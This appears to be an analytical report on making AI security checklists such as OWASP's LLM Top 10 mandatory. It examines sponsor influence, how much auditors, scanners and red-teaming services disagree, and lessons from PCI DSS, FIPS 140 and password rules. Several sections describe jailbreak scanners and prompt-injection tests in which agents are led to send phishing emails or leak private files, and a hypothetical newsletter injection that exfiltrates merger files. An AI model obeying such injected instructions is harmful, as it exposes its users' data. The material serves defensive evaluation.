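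The GenAI Security Project, which grew out of the LLM Top 10 after the letter, is organised more as the signatories wished, with its own board and sponsors. Most of the sponsors it has announced are in the security business. In September 2026 it welcomed the security companies F5 and WitnessAI as Gold Sponsors and two others as Silver, according to OWASP. The same press release promotes a directory of AI security products. Buyers may well find such a directory useful, but it means that the project ranking the risks also takes money from companies that sell protection against them and helps customers find those products.

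Sponsors get publicity for their money. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains the list to potential customers and mentions the company's Gold Sponsorship. On the AI Exchange's home page, OWASP invites sponsors to "gain visibility in the AI security community". The web Top 10 has also depended on sponsors, though not all of them sell security. OWASP names the consultancy Aspect Security as sponsor of the editions up to 2013, the design software company Autodesk for 2017 and the training company Secure Code Warrior for 2021.

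None of this shows that a sponsor has changed a ranking. Much of the advice in the 2026 LLM list earns vendors nothing, since a company can follow it by removing a tool or narrowing an account's permissions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no product to sell, gives similar advice. The risk of sponsor influence is greater for recommendations that require a purchase, such as software that monitors agents while they run. Several of the project's backers sell such software, and few independent experiments have tested it so far.

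OWASP's review board for the Agentic Top 10 included members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon, as well as Michael Bargury of Zenity, one of the project's backers. Including members from public bodies is an improvement on 2017, when outsiders had to find the problem in a published draft, but these members only advise, and OWASP can publish the text without their approval. OWASP could publish each ballot with the voters' employers grouped by type, so that a regulator could see whether an entry would have kept its place without the votes of people who sell a remedy for it.

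## How consistently auditors and testing tools reach the same verdict

An auditor or a testing tool decides whether a company complies with a mandatory checklist. If another auditor would have decided differently, a pass depends as much on the choice of auditor as on the company's security. Researchers can measure this consistency by having several assessors judge the same case and comparing their verdicts. No known study has done so with auditors using an OWASP AI list. The available evidence comes from payment security, the scoring of software flaws, tools that test AI models and a city law on hiring software.

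### One flawed shop and six scanning services

Online shops that take card payments must pass a remote security scan every quarter under the payment card industry's data security standard. The industry's council approves scanning firms, and each shop chooses and pays one. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested how strict the scans are, using a working online shop built with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass.

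The researchers tested six scanning services, four with the council's approval and two without. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service required and ordered another scan, to find the least a shop had to repair to be certified. All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Service | Price | Approved? | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
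|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same scanning engine) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

The services disagreed about what was wrong with the shop and what mattered. All of them detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, an automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required a repair. None detected that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection.

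A higher price did not mean stricter testing, since the $250 service left fewer flaws in place than the $2,995 one. Even the most thorough service missed two SQL injection flaws in the login pages. The shop's currency menu also caused it to report an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, so the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get the certificate.

The researchers then checked 1,203 real sites that took card payments, using 17 tests that would not disturb a live shop. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail. The researchers did not know which sites had passed a scan, but assumed that most had, because banks demand it. One flaw accounts for much of the total, since 63% of the sites loaded program code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. Only one of the six services had caught this flaw in the test shop. Some of the 86% may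 therefore reflect disagreement about how strictly to read the standard rather than careless scanning.

Scanning firms also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because shops may leave a firm that keeps failing them. Rahaman and colleagues still think the problem can be fixed, since one council controls who may scan. The council makes candidates scan its test site before it approves them, and it told the researchers that it keeps changing the site so that firms can't learn the answers.

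### How experts score the same flaw

Under the same payment rules, a shop must fix any flaw rated "medium" or worse, which means a score of 4.0 or more on the 0-to-10 Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers eight questions about the flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a user to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Two assessors who answer one question differently may therefore disagree about whether a shop passes.

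Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. The researchers chose common types of flaw and questions that experienced assessors already found difficult, so the results probably overstate disagreement across all CVSS scores. One of the flaws let an attacker plant code in a web page that would run for every visitor. Of the participants, 58% said the attack needed a user's action, because somebody has to open the page. Most of the others did not count an ordinary visit as an action. The official examples support the majority's answer, but about 30% of the participants had never read the documentation.

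On another question, whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, the participants split roughly 60 to 40 for every flaw. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." With a 60 to 40 split, two assessors picked at random give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% by chance.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had rated before, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 67 (57%) stayed at the same severity. The same assessor could therefore give a company a different result the next year. Years of experience made no measurable difference, but participants who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily to get a low total.

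Most participants still considered CVSS useful, and a rough score does help a company decide what to repair first and explain that decision to a customer. Inconsistent scoring is a bigger problem when a rule uses a score of 4.0 to separate passing from failing.

An auditor using the LLM Top 10 has less guidance than these assessors had, because CVSS breaks severity into defined questions with a fixed set of answers. There is little reason to expect auditors to agree more closely.

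### Scanners for language models

Software can take over part of the judgement. An automated scanner for language models has an attacker, which sends hostile prompts, and an evaluator, which decides whether each answer counts as a successful attack. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four widely used scanners against the same four models. All four scanners tried jailbreaks, with these success rates:

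| Model | Garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 73% | 8% | 57% | 51% |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 9% | 8% | 49% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 10% | 45% |

The scanners' results differ even on which model is weakest. Command R has the worst result in three of the four columns, but PyRIT's attacks succeeded against it less often than against GPT-4o. A company that had to submit "an automated scan" of an assistant built on Command R could report an attack success rate of 73% or 8%, depending on which free tool it used.

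Both figures may be correct, because each scanner uses its own prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons of this kind. To get comparable results, a regulator would have to specify the tool, its version and the set of attacks.

The evaluators also make mistakes. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand and found error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. One evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it classified a model's offer to produce unethical content as safe.

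*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured the evaluator's influence by changing only the evaluator and keeping Garak's attacks and the models' answers the same. It compared Garak's own evaluators, most of which look for set words and patterns, with a language model that judged each answer against a general description of success. The two disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of the answers in six of them.

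A third evaluator, another language model, independently judged the answers in those 22 categories. It agreed with Garak's evaluators 72% of the time and with the first language model 89% of the time. Erez and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they depend on how reliable the third evaluator is. It matched the labels of one of the researchers on 93% of a sample of 200. Garak's evaluators did better than the first language model in four categories, so replacing them all would make some results worse.

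For the company with the email assistant, the most relevant attacks are those that hide hostile instructions in a longer text. The two kinds of evaluator did about equally well on these, at 89% and 91%. The gap was much wider for requests to write malware, at 21% and 95%. Reliability therefore varies too much between categories for a single warning about unreliable scanners. Using the language model added $5.25 to the cost of a full scan, which is little to pay for better verdicts in categories such as malware requests.

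### Four services attacking the same agents

A tool that attacks an agent can check what the agent did instead of interpreting what it wrote. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated attack services on the same ten applications, including a shop, a coding tool and an email agent. It defined 46 scenarios, each with a specific violation for the service to cause, and ran every service three times on each. A separate program determined whether the attack had worked, for example by looking for real customer data in the shop's outgoing mail.

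At least one of the services succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios. All four succeeded in 12, two succeeded in another two, and only one succeeded in the remaining four. Two services picked at random would therefore give the same verdict on about 93% of all the scenarios, and on 81% of those 18. The services agreed much more often than the model scanners did, probably because they all had the same goals and the same judge.

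Some of the agreement may come from weaknesses the services share. All of them used GPT models to write their attacks, and none succeeded in the other 28 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues warn that failed attacks do not show that an agent is secure. Results also depended on the number of runs, as two of the services each broke 15 scenarios over three runs but only about 12 in an average single run.

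The email agent's results show that a verdict can depend on a single run. All four services got the agent to send phishing emails in every run, so an auditor using any of them would have failed it on that point. But only one service got it to leak private information from its knowledge base, and only in one of three runs. Auditors using the other three would have missed the leak, although it is the flaw most like the theft of the merger files.

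Tools can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Developers extend agents with "skills", packages of instructions that an attacker can tamper with, and several companies offer scanners for them. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compares such scanners on the same infected files and checks whether each alarm concerns the planted injection or unrelated content. If two scanners flag a file but only one has found the attack, a company that deletes only what the other flagged will still have a dangerous skill.

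### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 allow a comparison between human reviewers. The law requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and to post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the rates. This is mostly arithmetic, so reviewers should agree on it more easily than on whether a language model resists manipulation.

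New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office then examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

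The state's reviewers attributed the gap largely to procedure. The city's staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison therefore reflects differences in care as well as in how people read the law. The 17 problems are still only potential ones, because the department declined to investigate them fully. It said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited.

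An employer's posted documents could therefore satisfy one authority and not the other. The department has since agreed to strengthen its reviews, including by asking for demonstrations of the hiring tools. Demonstrations would let reviewers see what the tools do, which they can't see from the posted audits.

### Why agents are harder to audit

An agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so two equally careful auditors can reach different verdicts by chance. Suppose the hidden paragraph in the newsletter makes the email assistant leak the merger files once in every 100 tries on average. Two auditors each try it 100 times, and each fails the assistant if the attack works at least once.

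If an attack works on 1% of tries and two auditors each try it 100 times, each has a 36.6% chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 63.4% chance of finding it. Both find it 40.2% of the time (0.634²) and both miss it 13.4% of the time (0.366²), so they agree 53.6% of the time. In the other 46.4% of cases, the company passes with one auditor and fails with the other, although neither has made a mistake.

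| Tries by each auditor | Each finds the attack | Both find it | Both miss it | They agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 82% | 83% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 13% | 54% |
| 300 | 95% | 90% | 0.2% | 91% |

Auditors who make only ten attempts agree more often than those who make 100, because nearly all of them miss the attack. A regulator that measured only consistency might reward cursory testing, so it would also need to measure how many real flaws auditors find.

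At 300 tries the auditors are consistent and usually right, but the tests take a long time. Runs on one of the services that Zhou and colleagues tested took two minutes on average. At that speed, 300 runs of one scenario would take ten hours, and 300 runs of each of the 46 scenarios would take 19 days. An auditor can run tests in parallel, but she still has to pay for them. She would need about 3,000 tries to have the same 95% chance of finding an attack that works once in 1,000 tries.

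Auditors could avoid some needless conflict by reporting counts as well as verdicts. At the usual 95% confidence level, no successful attacks in 100 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and one in 100 with a rate of up to about 5%. A reader who saw only "pass" for the first result and "fail" for the second would think the auditors disagreed completely, even though their measurements were nearly the same.

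The calculation assumes that both auditors use the same message and that each try is independent of the last. But auditors write their own messages, and one may be a better attacker than the other. An earlier try can also affect a later one, for example by leaving a note in the agent's memory or an email in the mailbox. Zhou and colleagues restored every application to a saved state before each run, which an auditor working on a company's live assistant may not be able to do.

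Verdicts also depend on access, since an auditor may need the mail server's records to see that the file was sent. Auditors may treat invalid or incomplete tests differently. Zhou and colleagues discarded ten of them. An auditor who counted such tests as attacks the agent resisted would make the agent look safer than it was.

Even a sound verdict may not last. Suppose the first auditor finds nothing in 100 tries, and a month later the supplier updates the model behind the assistant. If the update raises the attack's success rate from 1% to 5%, a second auditor who makes 100 tries has a 99% chance of finding it. The company's managers would then see two contradictory reports, although they have not changed the assistant themselves. An update can also fix a fault that an earlier report describes.

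An audit report should therefore identify the exact version of the model, as Zhou and colleagues do by giving dated versions. It should also specify which changes require a new test, such as a different model, an added tool or a rewritten system prompt. If the supplier still offers the old version, the second auditor can repeat her attack on it. That would help show whether the assistant had changed or the first auditor had missed something.

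### Attempts to make audits consistent

Several organisations have published material that could reduce these differences, but no known study has measured whether it does. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. These include requirements for auditors' competence. Such rules address the problem in New York, where reviewers neglected their own procedures. They do much less to reduce the variation between attack tests, because a management-system audit may not include any attacks.

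OWASP's AI Testing Guide gives testers procedures for particular attacks, including direct and indirect prompt injection, so two auditors who follow it should at least look for the same things. They could still reach different verdicts if they tried an attack a different number of times or defined a successful attack differently.

AISVS, OWASP's verification standard for AI, has 191 requirements, which gives auditors many chances to differ even though they should seldom disagree about the simpler ones. If two auditors agreed on each requirement 99% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all 191 only 15% of the time (0.99¹⁹¹). A certificate that depended on meeting every requirement could be granted or refused because of one or two disputed items. Publishing the result for each requirement would be fairer, because a buyer could see whether the disputed item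 was an overdue change of credentials or an assistant that can send out any file.

Before relying on the AI Exchange's certification, a buyer should find out whether it covers a person's knowledge or a system that somebody has tested. Only the second would be a verdict on the email assistant, and the buyer would then need to know how the assessors tested it. India's CERT-In has told its accredited auditors not to use short lists as standards. This rules out one vague standard, but auditors may still apply the longer documents differently.

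An accreditation body could test auditors more directly by following the example of the payment card council's test site. It could build an email assistant with known flaws and have every candidate auditor examine it. Some flaws should appear in only one try out of 100, and the assistant should also have a few harmless features that look suspicious, to catch auditors who raise false alarms. Brokman and colleagues propose a similar rule for scanners, under which a tool would qualify to test for a type of attack only if its evaluator reached a minimum accuracy. Rahaman and colleagues spent only $1,198 on their scans, two of which were free trials. Testing human auditors would cost more, but the body could use the same flawed assistant for many of them.

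## What happened when earlier security standards became rules

Four older cases from computer security show how standards age once they become rules. No AI checklist has been compulsory long enough to show this. The payment card industry wrote OWASP's web Top 10 into its contracts. The US defence department required its contractors to follow a catalogue of safeguards that NIST kept revising. US federal agencies may rely only on encryption software that has passed a government-backed test. Many offices still make staff change their passwords regularly, years after the experts who recommended this changed their minds. These cases are well documented because they caused trouble, so they are better evidence of how such rules go wrong than of how often.

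### The payment card industry and the web Top 10

Businesses that handle payment card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), first published in December 2004. Card companies impose it by contract on banks, which impose it on the shops they serve. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa formed a council to maintain the standard and to train and certify the firms that check compliance. The card companies continued to enforce the standard themselves, as Grossman (2006) explained when version 1.1 came out.

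Section 6.5 of that version, which the blogger singhshardul reproduced in *Application Security* (2007), covered web applications. It required businesses to follow "secure coding guidelines such as the Open Web Application Security Project guidelines" and prevent a series of common flaws. The drafters had taken these flaws from OWASP's 2004 list and kept them in the same order.

In *OWASP Top Ten*, a message to a security mailing list, OWASP's founder Mark Curphey (2005) called the payment industry's adoption of the list "a dangerous issue". He pointed out that the list mixed attacks such as injection, program flaws such as buffer overflows, and safeguards such as access control, so a claim to cover all ten had no definite meaning. A scanning firm could truthfully say that it detected "insecure storage" because it had once found an account number in a cookie, yet miss badly designed encryption.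 Curphey had recently examined a site that passed a Top Ten test even though an attacker could have taken it over completely.

MasterCard ran into the same difficulty. In July 2005 it told its approved scanning firms to test for all ten risks. On March 23, 2006 it reduced the list to SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that then runs in visitors' browsers, according to SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS*. MasterCard explained that firms varied too much in their ability to detect the other eight without intrusive tests.

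SC Media accused MasterCard of lowering the bar to suit the scanners. MasterCard had a point, because a scan must not crash a working shop and a test with erratic results doesn't protect anyone. But the standard itself still covered ten risks, while the routine scan of a shop's own web software covered only two. The council kept the shorter test in its *Technical and Operational Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors (ASVs)* (2006). A shop owner who knew that the standard was based on the Top 10 could easily have thought a clean scan showed more than it did.

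Version 1.1 also required businesses, from June 30, 2008, either to have specialists review their application code or to install an application firewall, which filters hostile traffic before it reaches a website. Grossman, whose company sold website scans, estimated that reviewing 50,000 sites a year at about $40,000 each would cost $2 billion and require 6,675 full-time reviewers. He predicted a surge in firewalls. The council later indicated that automated testing tools might also count as a review if a business's staff knew how to use them.

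A company that could secure its email assistant by redesigning it or buying a filter would face the same temptation, because the filter would probably be cheaper. But adaptive attackers beat every filter in the largest published test.

### From a copied list to categories of attack

The council changed the way it used OWASP's list several times.

| Version of PCI DSS | Date | Treatment of web application flaws |
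|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | September 2006 | Names OWASP's guidelines and prints the flaws from the 2004 list |
| 1.2.1 | July 2009 | Prints ten flaws, but requires OWASP's current version once OWASP updates it |
| 2.0 | October 2010 | Names OWASP as one example among several |
| 3.2.1 | May 2018 | Prints ten items, but requires "current best practices" as these change |
| 4.0 | March 2022 | Replaces the ten items with broad categories of attack |

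The copied list soon went out of date. OWASP's 2007 edition added cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. A business working through the flaws listed in version 1.1 would not have found it, and the council did not replace that version until October 2008.

The council then tried requiring businesses to follow the latest edition of OWASP's guide. *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10* (Coates, 2009) quotes the clause, which said that if OWASP updated the guide, "the current version must be used". The article explained that the draft due that November would not yet be binding, but that compliance would "immediately" require defences against the new risks once OWASP finished the list. OWASP finished it in April 2010, so a business that passed its assessment in March could have been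 in breach by May without changing anything. A court might strike down such a clause in a state law, as one did in Pennsylvania, but these businesses had agreed to theirs by contract.

The clause's reference to "the OWASP guide" was also ambiguous, because OWASP had a much longer document that it called its Guide. Coates took the clause to mean the Top 10, which fits the ten printed items, but a careful reader could have prepared for the Guide by mistake.

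In 2010 the council stopped tying the standard to OWASP alone. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS 2.0 and PA-DSS 2.0 Summary of Changes* describes the aim as expanding the examples "to include more than OWASP". The council added CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, and the secure coding rules of CERT, a US research centre. It classed this as a clarification, although the security firm Qualys told its customers that the standard was "not tied to OWASP guidelines anymore" (Qualys' *PCI DSS 2.0 Published* (2010)). The council also began revising the standard every three years instead of every two, which gave any printed list more time to become outdated.

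By version 3.2.1, the clause required businesses to keep up with changing guidance. Cloudaware's *6.5 Address common coding vulnerabilities in software-development processes* reproduces its note, which told businesses to use "the current best practices" when sources such as OWASP's changed. This kept the clause from becoming outdated but left assessors to decide what was current. OWASP added server-side request forgery to its web list in 2021, and none of the ten items printed in the clause named it. In 2022, a business that ignored the new entry could have failed with one assessor and passed with another who checked only the printed items.

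Requirement 6.2.4 of version 4.0 groups attacks into six categories rather than listing ten items: injection, attacks on data, attacks on cryptography, attacks on business logic (misuse of what an application is designed to do), attacks on access control, and any other attacks the business has identified as high-risk. At first, version 4.0 let businesses protect their public web applications either by having them reviewed at least once a year and after significant changes, or by installing an automated tool that continually detects and blocks attacks. A review had to include "all common software attacks in Requirement 6.2.4", according to the text reproduced by Vulners. The automated tool has been compulsory since March 31, 2025.

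The change seems to follow from the council's approach to the whole edition. In its *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022), the council explains that it rewrote instructions as objectives and moved examples into the guidance. It replaced "firewalls" with "network security controls" and "anti-virus" with "anti-malware" so that businesses could use a wider range of technology. It appears to have treated named flaws the same way. A new kind of injection now falls under the standard without an amendment, though a developer learns less from "attacks on business logic" than from the name of a particular flaw.

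The council also lets businesses meet many requirements with their own methods if they can show that those methods achieve the stated objective. Many of the new requirements were only best practice until March 31, 2025, three years after publication, so businesses did not face the overnight compliance deadline that Coates had expected in 2009.

The wording does not prevent weak testing. The six scanning services that certified a deliberately flawed shop did so long after the standard had dropped its exclusive link to OWASP.

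### Retiring SSL and early TLS

The council has also had to remove encryption protocols its standard once allowed. SSL and its successor, TLS, encrypt traffic between a browser and a website. In October 2014 researchers disclosed POODLE, an attack on SSL version 3. The council responded in April 2015 with version 3.1 of the standard, which gave businesses until June 2016 to stop using SSL and the earliest version of TLS.

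That December the council moved the deadline to June 30, 2018 (Gray, 2015, *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*). Its *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) said that the new dates overrode those in version 3.1. A business that read only the standard would have had the wrong deadline until the next version appeared.

The council's general manager, Stephen Orfei, said early feedback had suggested the change "would be technically simple, and it was". But discussions with shops, payment processors and banks had raised many business problems, according to Professional Security's *PCI DSS deadline back to 2018*. A shop that switched off the old protocols would lose any customer or supplier whose equipment could not use the new ones.

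Jeremy King, the council's international director, told eWeek that "we're not seeing criminals accessing cardholder data through these vulnerabilities". This was reasonable to consider, since a rushed migration causes problems too. But an attacker who intercepts traffic between a customer and a shop may leave no trace on the shop's computers, so the lack of known thefts was weaker evidence than it seemed.

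In the meantime, a scan could still fail a shop for using SSL. The shop then had to give the scanning firm documented confirmation that it had a plan to reduce the risk and migrate, as the council explained in *Are You Ready for 30 June 2018*. The council also let some payment terminals keep the old protocols if they had up-to-date patches and did not use weak encryption. These exceptions at least put the remaining risk on record.

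Businesses therefore had three years and eight months from the disclosure of POODLE to the final deadline, although a replacement protocol already existed. In 2015 the council set TLS 1.1 as the minimum, and the body that maintains the internet's technical standards formally retired that version in March 2021.

### Defence contracts and SP 800-171

US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must protect it according to NIST's SP 800-171. The Defense Department's standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, required whichever revision was in effect when the department issued the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid.

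This rule requires the latest edition of the standard, but a new revision applies only to new contracts. That works badly for a company with many contracts. If it won one before a revision and another after, it would have to maintain two versions of the same safeguards for the department, quite possibly on the same computers.

NIST was due to publish Revision 3 in May 2024. On May 2, the Department of Defense issued a *class deviation*, an order that changes a standard clause in a whole class of contracts, and specified Revision 2. Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024) reported the order the next day. NIST published Revision 3 on May 14, according to Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements*.

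Both contractors and the Defense Department needed time to prepare for the new revision of NIST SP 800-171. Lockheed Martin told suppliers in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD’s “Just-in-Time” Class Deviation* (2024) that moving to it would be "a significant undertaking for the industry". Clark Hill says the deviation gave the department time to align its own supporting arrangements.

The most important of these was CMMC, the department's scheme for assessing and certifying contractors' security. Its proposed rule named Revision 2. Summit 7's *Crisis Averted* explains that, without the freeze, a contractor would have had to adopt Revision 3 to satisfy the contract clause and keep up Revision 2 to obtain the certificate. Summit 7, which sells compliance services to contractors, points out that a grace period of 6, 12 or 18 months would only have postponed the conflict. The contract clause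 followed NIST's revisions automatically, while the CMMC rule needed a formal amendment to catch up.

*Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), by the law firm Wiley, fairly describes the order as the department taking back control of its own requirements. Until May 2024, NIST could change what future contracts required just by publishing a document. Now the department decides when a revision applies, as the European Commission does when it cites a harmonised standard.

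The freeze took effect in a day and has no end date. When the department began writing CMMC into contracts in November 2025, the certification rule still named Revision 2. No later move to Revision 3 is known, so in 2026 contractors must still follow a text that NIST replaced more than two years ago. In April 2025 the department published values for the settings that Revision 3 leaves to each agency, which suggests that it intends to adopt the revision eventually. To do so, it would have to lift the freeze and amend the certification rule, which may take years.

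### Validated encryption and the patch problem

A US federal agency that encrypts information must use a validated *cryptographic module*, the software or hardware that does the encrypting. An independent laboratory tests the module against a standard called FIPS 140, and NIST reviews the result with its Canadian partner. More than 1,000 modules are active, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as "providing no protection", so it treats the data as unencrypted.

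This strictness makes sense because encryption with a serious mistake in it can look exactly like encryption that works, so an agency cannot judge a product by using it. But a validation applies only to a particular version. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a security vendor, advises companies to confirm that each certificate matches "the exact software or firmware version deployed, not just the product family".

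Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in version 3.0 of a supplier's validated module, and the supplier releases a repaired version, 3.0.1, a week later. An agency must then choose between keeping the flawed version, which is certified, and installing the repair, which isn't, so that in principle its data count as unprotected. NIST offers a shorter review for changes that fix publicly listed vulnerabilities, but the supplier still has to go through a laboratory, and attackers can read the vulnerability notice in the meantime. Nobody seems to have counted how often agencies delay a patch for this reason.

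Moving to a new edition of the standard took much longer than a patch. The US Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and laboratories could submit modules under it from September 2020, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. NIST stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2 in April 2022. It let agencies choose modules validated under FIPS 140-2 for new systems until September 21, 2026, seven years after the new standard took effect.

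Under NIST's timetable, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a *historical list* at the cut-off, but agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems. An agency that started building a system on September 22 could not choose a module that was still allowed in older systems, even though the module itself had not changed.

Most of the delay came from the process, not the content. NIST describes "few major technical requirement changes" but several procedural ones, and it lacked the capacity to handle them quickly. It was already reporting a "significant backlog" days before it opened the new scheme (*Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, 2020). In June 2024 it began granting interim validations to modules submitted before January 2024. These last two years instead of five, and NIST credits them with greatly speeding up its reviews.

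There was still a queue in June 2026, when sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), from a project that tracks security certificates, counted 233 entries on the list of modules under test. One of them, a family of storage adapters, had been listed in August 2024. The list does not show who caused a delay, so some of these suppliers may have been slow themselves.

The new standard, FIPS 140-3, also relies on a fixed edition of another standard. NIST no longer sets out the requirements for modules itself but refers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard. That edition was seven years old when the Secretary approved FIPS 140-3 and fourteen years old when agencies completed their long transition to the new standard. ISO published a new edition in 2025.

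### Password changes that outlived the advice

Many organisations used to make staff choose a new password every 90 days, so that a stolen password would soon stop working and an attacker trying to guess one would run out of time. Researchers then found that people respond by making small changes to the old password, which an attacker who knows it can often guess. In one study, half of the stolen logins were in use within twelve hours, so a change every 90 days would have come too late for them.

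NIST dropped its support for regular password changes in a 2016 draft and advised against them in the final text of June 2017. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) followed at the start of 2020. In *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) studied how German companies responded. In late 2020, 2022 and 2023, they surveyed people responsible for logins and compared the answers with a 2019 survey.

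| Companies' password policy | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Requires regular changes (mentioned in an open question) | 72.2% | 35.0% |
| Requires regular changes (direct question) | Not asked | 45% |
| Requires a change every 90 days | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| Expressly has no regular changes | 1.9% | 22.5% |

On the same question, the share fell by about half, from 72.2% in 2019 to 35.0% in 2023. In their conclusion, Gerlitz and colleagues compare 72.2% with 45%, but the 45% comes from a different question. The real share was probably higher in both years, because in 2023 a tenth of the participants forgot to mention the rule until asked. The surveys were also small (54 companies in 2019 and 80 in 2023) and did not cover the same set of companies.

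All the participants were recruited through the BSI's own newsletter, so they may have been quicker than most to follow its advice. Gerlitz and colleagues warn that an interest in security could also have the opposite effect, if it leads companies to keep every measure that might help a little. Even among these participants, a quarter of those surveyed in 2020 did not know that the advice had changed.

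Many companies kept the rule because they believed in it. Of the 36 participants who gave reasons in 2023, 17 mentioned security. Others were following somebody else's requirement, with five citing official rules, four their chief executive or internal policy, and three customers. Some companies still had to satisfy PCI DSS. One participant whose company was trying to drop the rule wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced."

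Following the BSI's catalogue is one way to get certified under ISO/IEC 27001. Certificates last three years, with an audit every year, so Gerlitz and colleagues reasoned that a change in the catalogue should reach certified companies within three years. The 2023 survey took place just after that period ended. But only 27.5% of its participants reported a security certification, so the result does not show that certified companies in particular failed to keep up.

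In 2022, version 4.0 of the payment industry council's standard kept the rule that passwords must be changed every 90 days for systems without multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password), according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1, Hello PCI DSS 4.0*. This is a defensible compromise, since a password matters more when it is the only barrier. The BSI makes a similar allowance for companies that have no other way to detect stolen passwords. But a company could still fail a payment audit in 2022 for following advice NIST had given five years earlier.

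Old advice can last even when no auditor enforces it. *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated* (2025), written by researchers in Germany in January 2025, responds to media outlets that still promote the day every February 1. NIST's 2024 draft turned its earlier recommendation against regular password changes into a requirement, as a post quoted on the personal blog The Wiert Corner pointed out, and the final text of August 2025 kept the requirement.

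The stronger wording matters because a recommendation to stop doing something is hard to enforce. An auditor working from an old rule could mark a company down for not changing passwords, but no auditor would have marked it down for changing them under NIST's 2017 advice. A cautious manager therefore had good reason to keep requiring the changes.

Security practices change faster when the better option is easy to adopt. Gerlitz and colleagues cite the spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. About 32% of the pages that Firefox users visited supported it in 2015, when a free certificate service was just starting, and nearly 80% did by 2022. Replacing regular password changes is harder, because a company needs some other way to detect stolen passwords. Of the 66 participants who answered a question about this in 2023, 25 reported having no technical means of detecting them.

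### Where the failures came from

The five histories (counting the retirement of SSL separately) went wrong in different places.

| Case | Problems with the list or standard | Problems with the citation | Problems with the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS and the web Top 10 | Vague entries of different kinds | A copied list went stale; its replacement allowed no time to adapt | Scanners tested for two risks out of ten |
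| SSL and early TLS | None; the advice was right | A bulletin overrode the printed deadline | A failed scan could be excused by a migration plan |
| SP 800-171 | None evident | One rule followed new revisions and another did not | Assessors would have used a different revision from the contract |
| FIPS 140 | Few | The 2019 standard relies on a 2012 text | A repair can invalidate the certificate |
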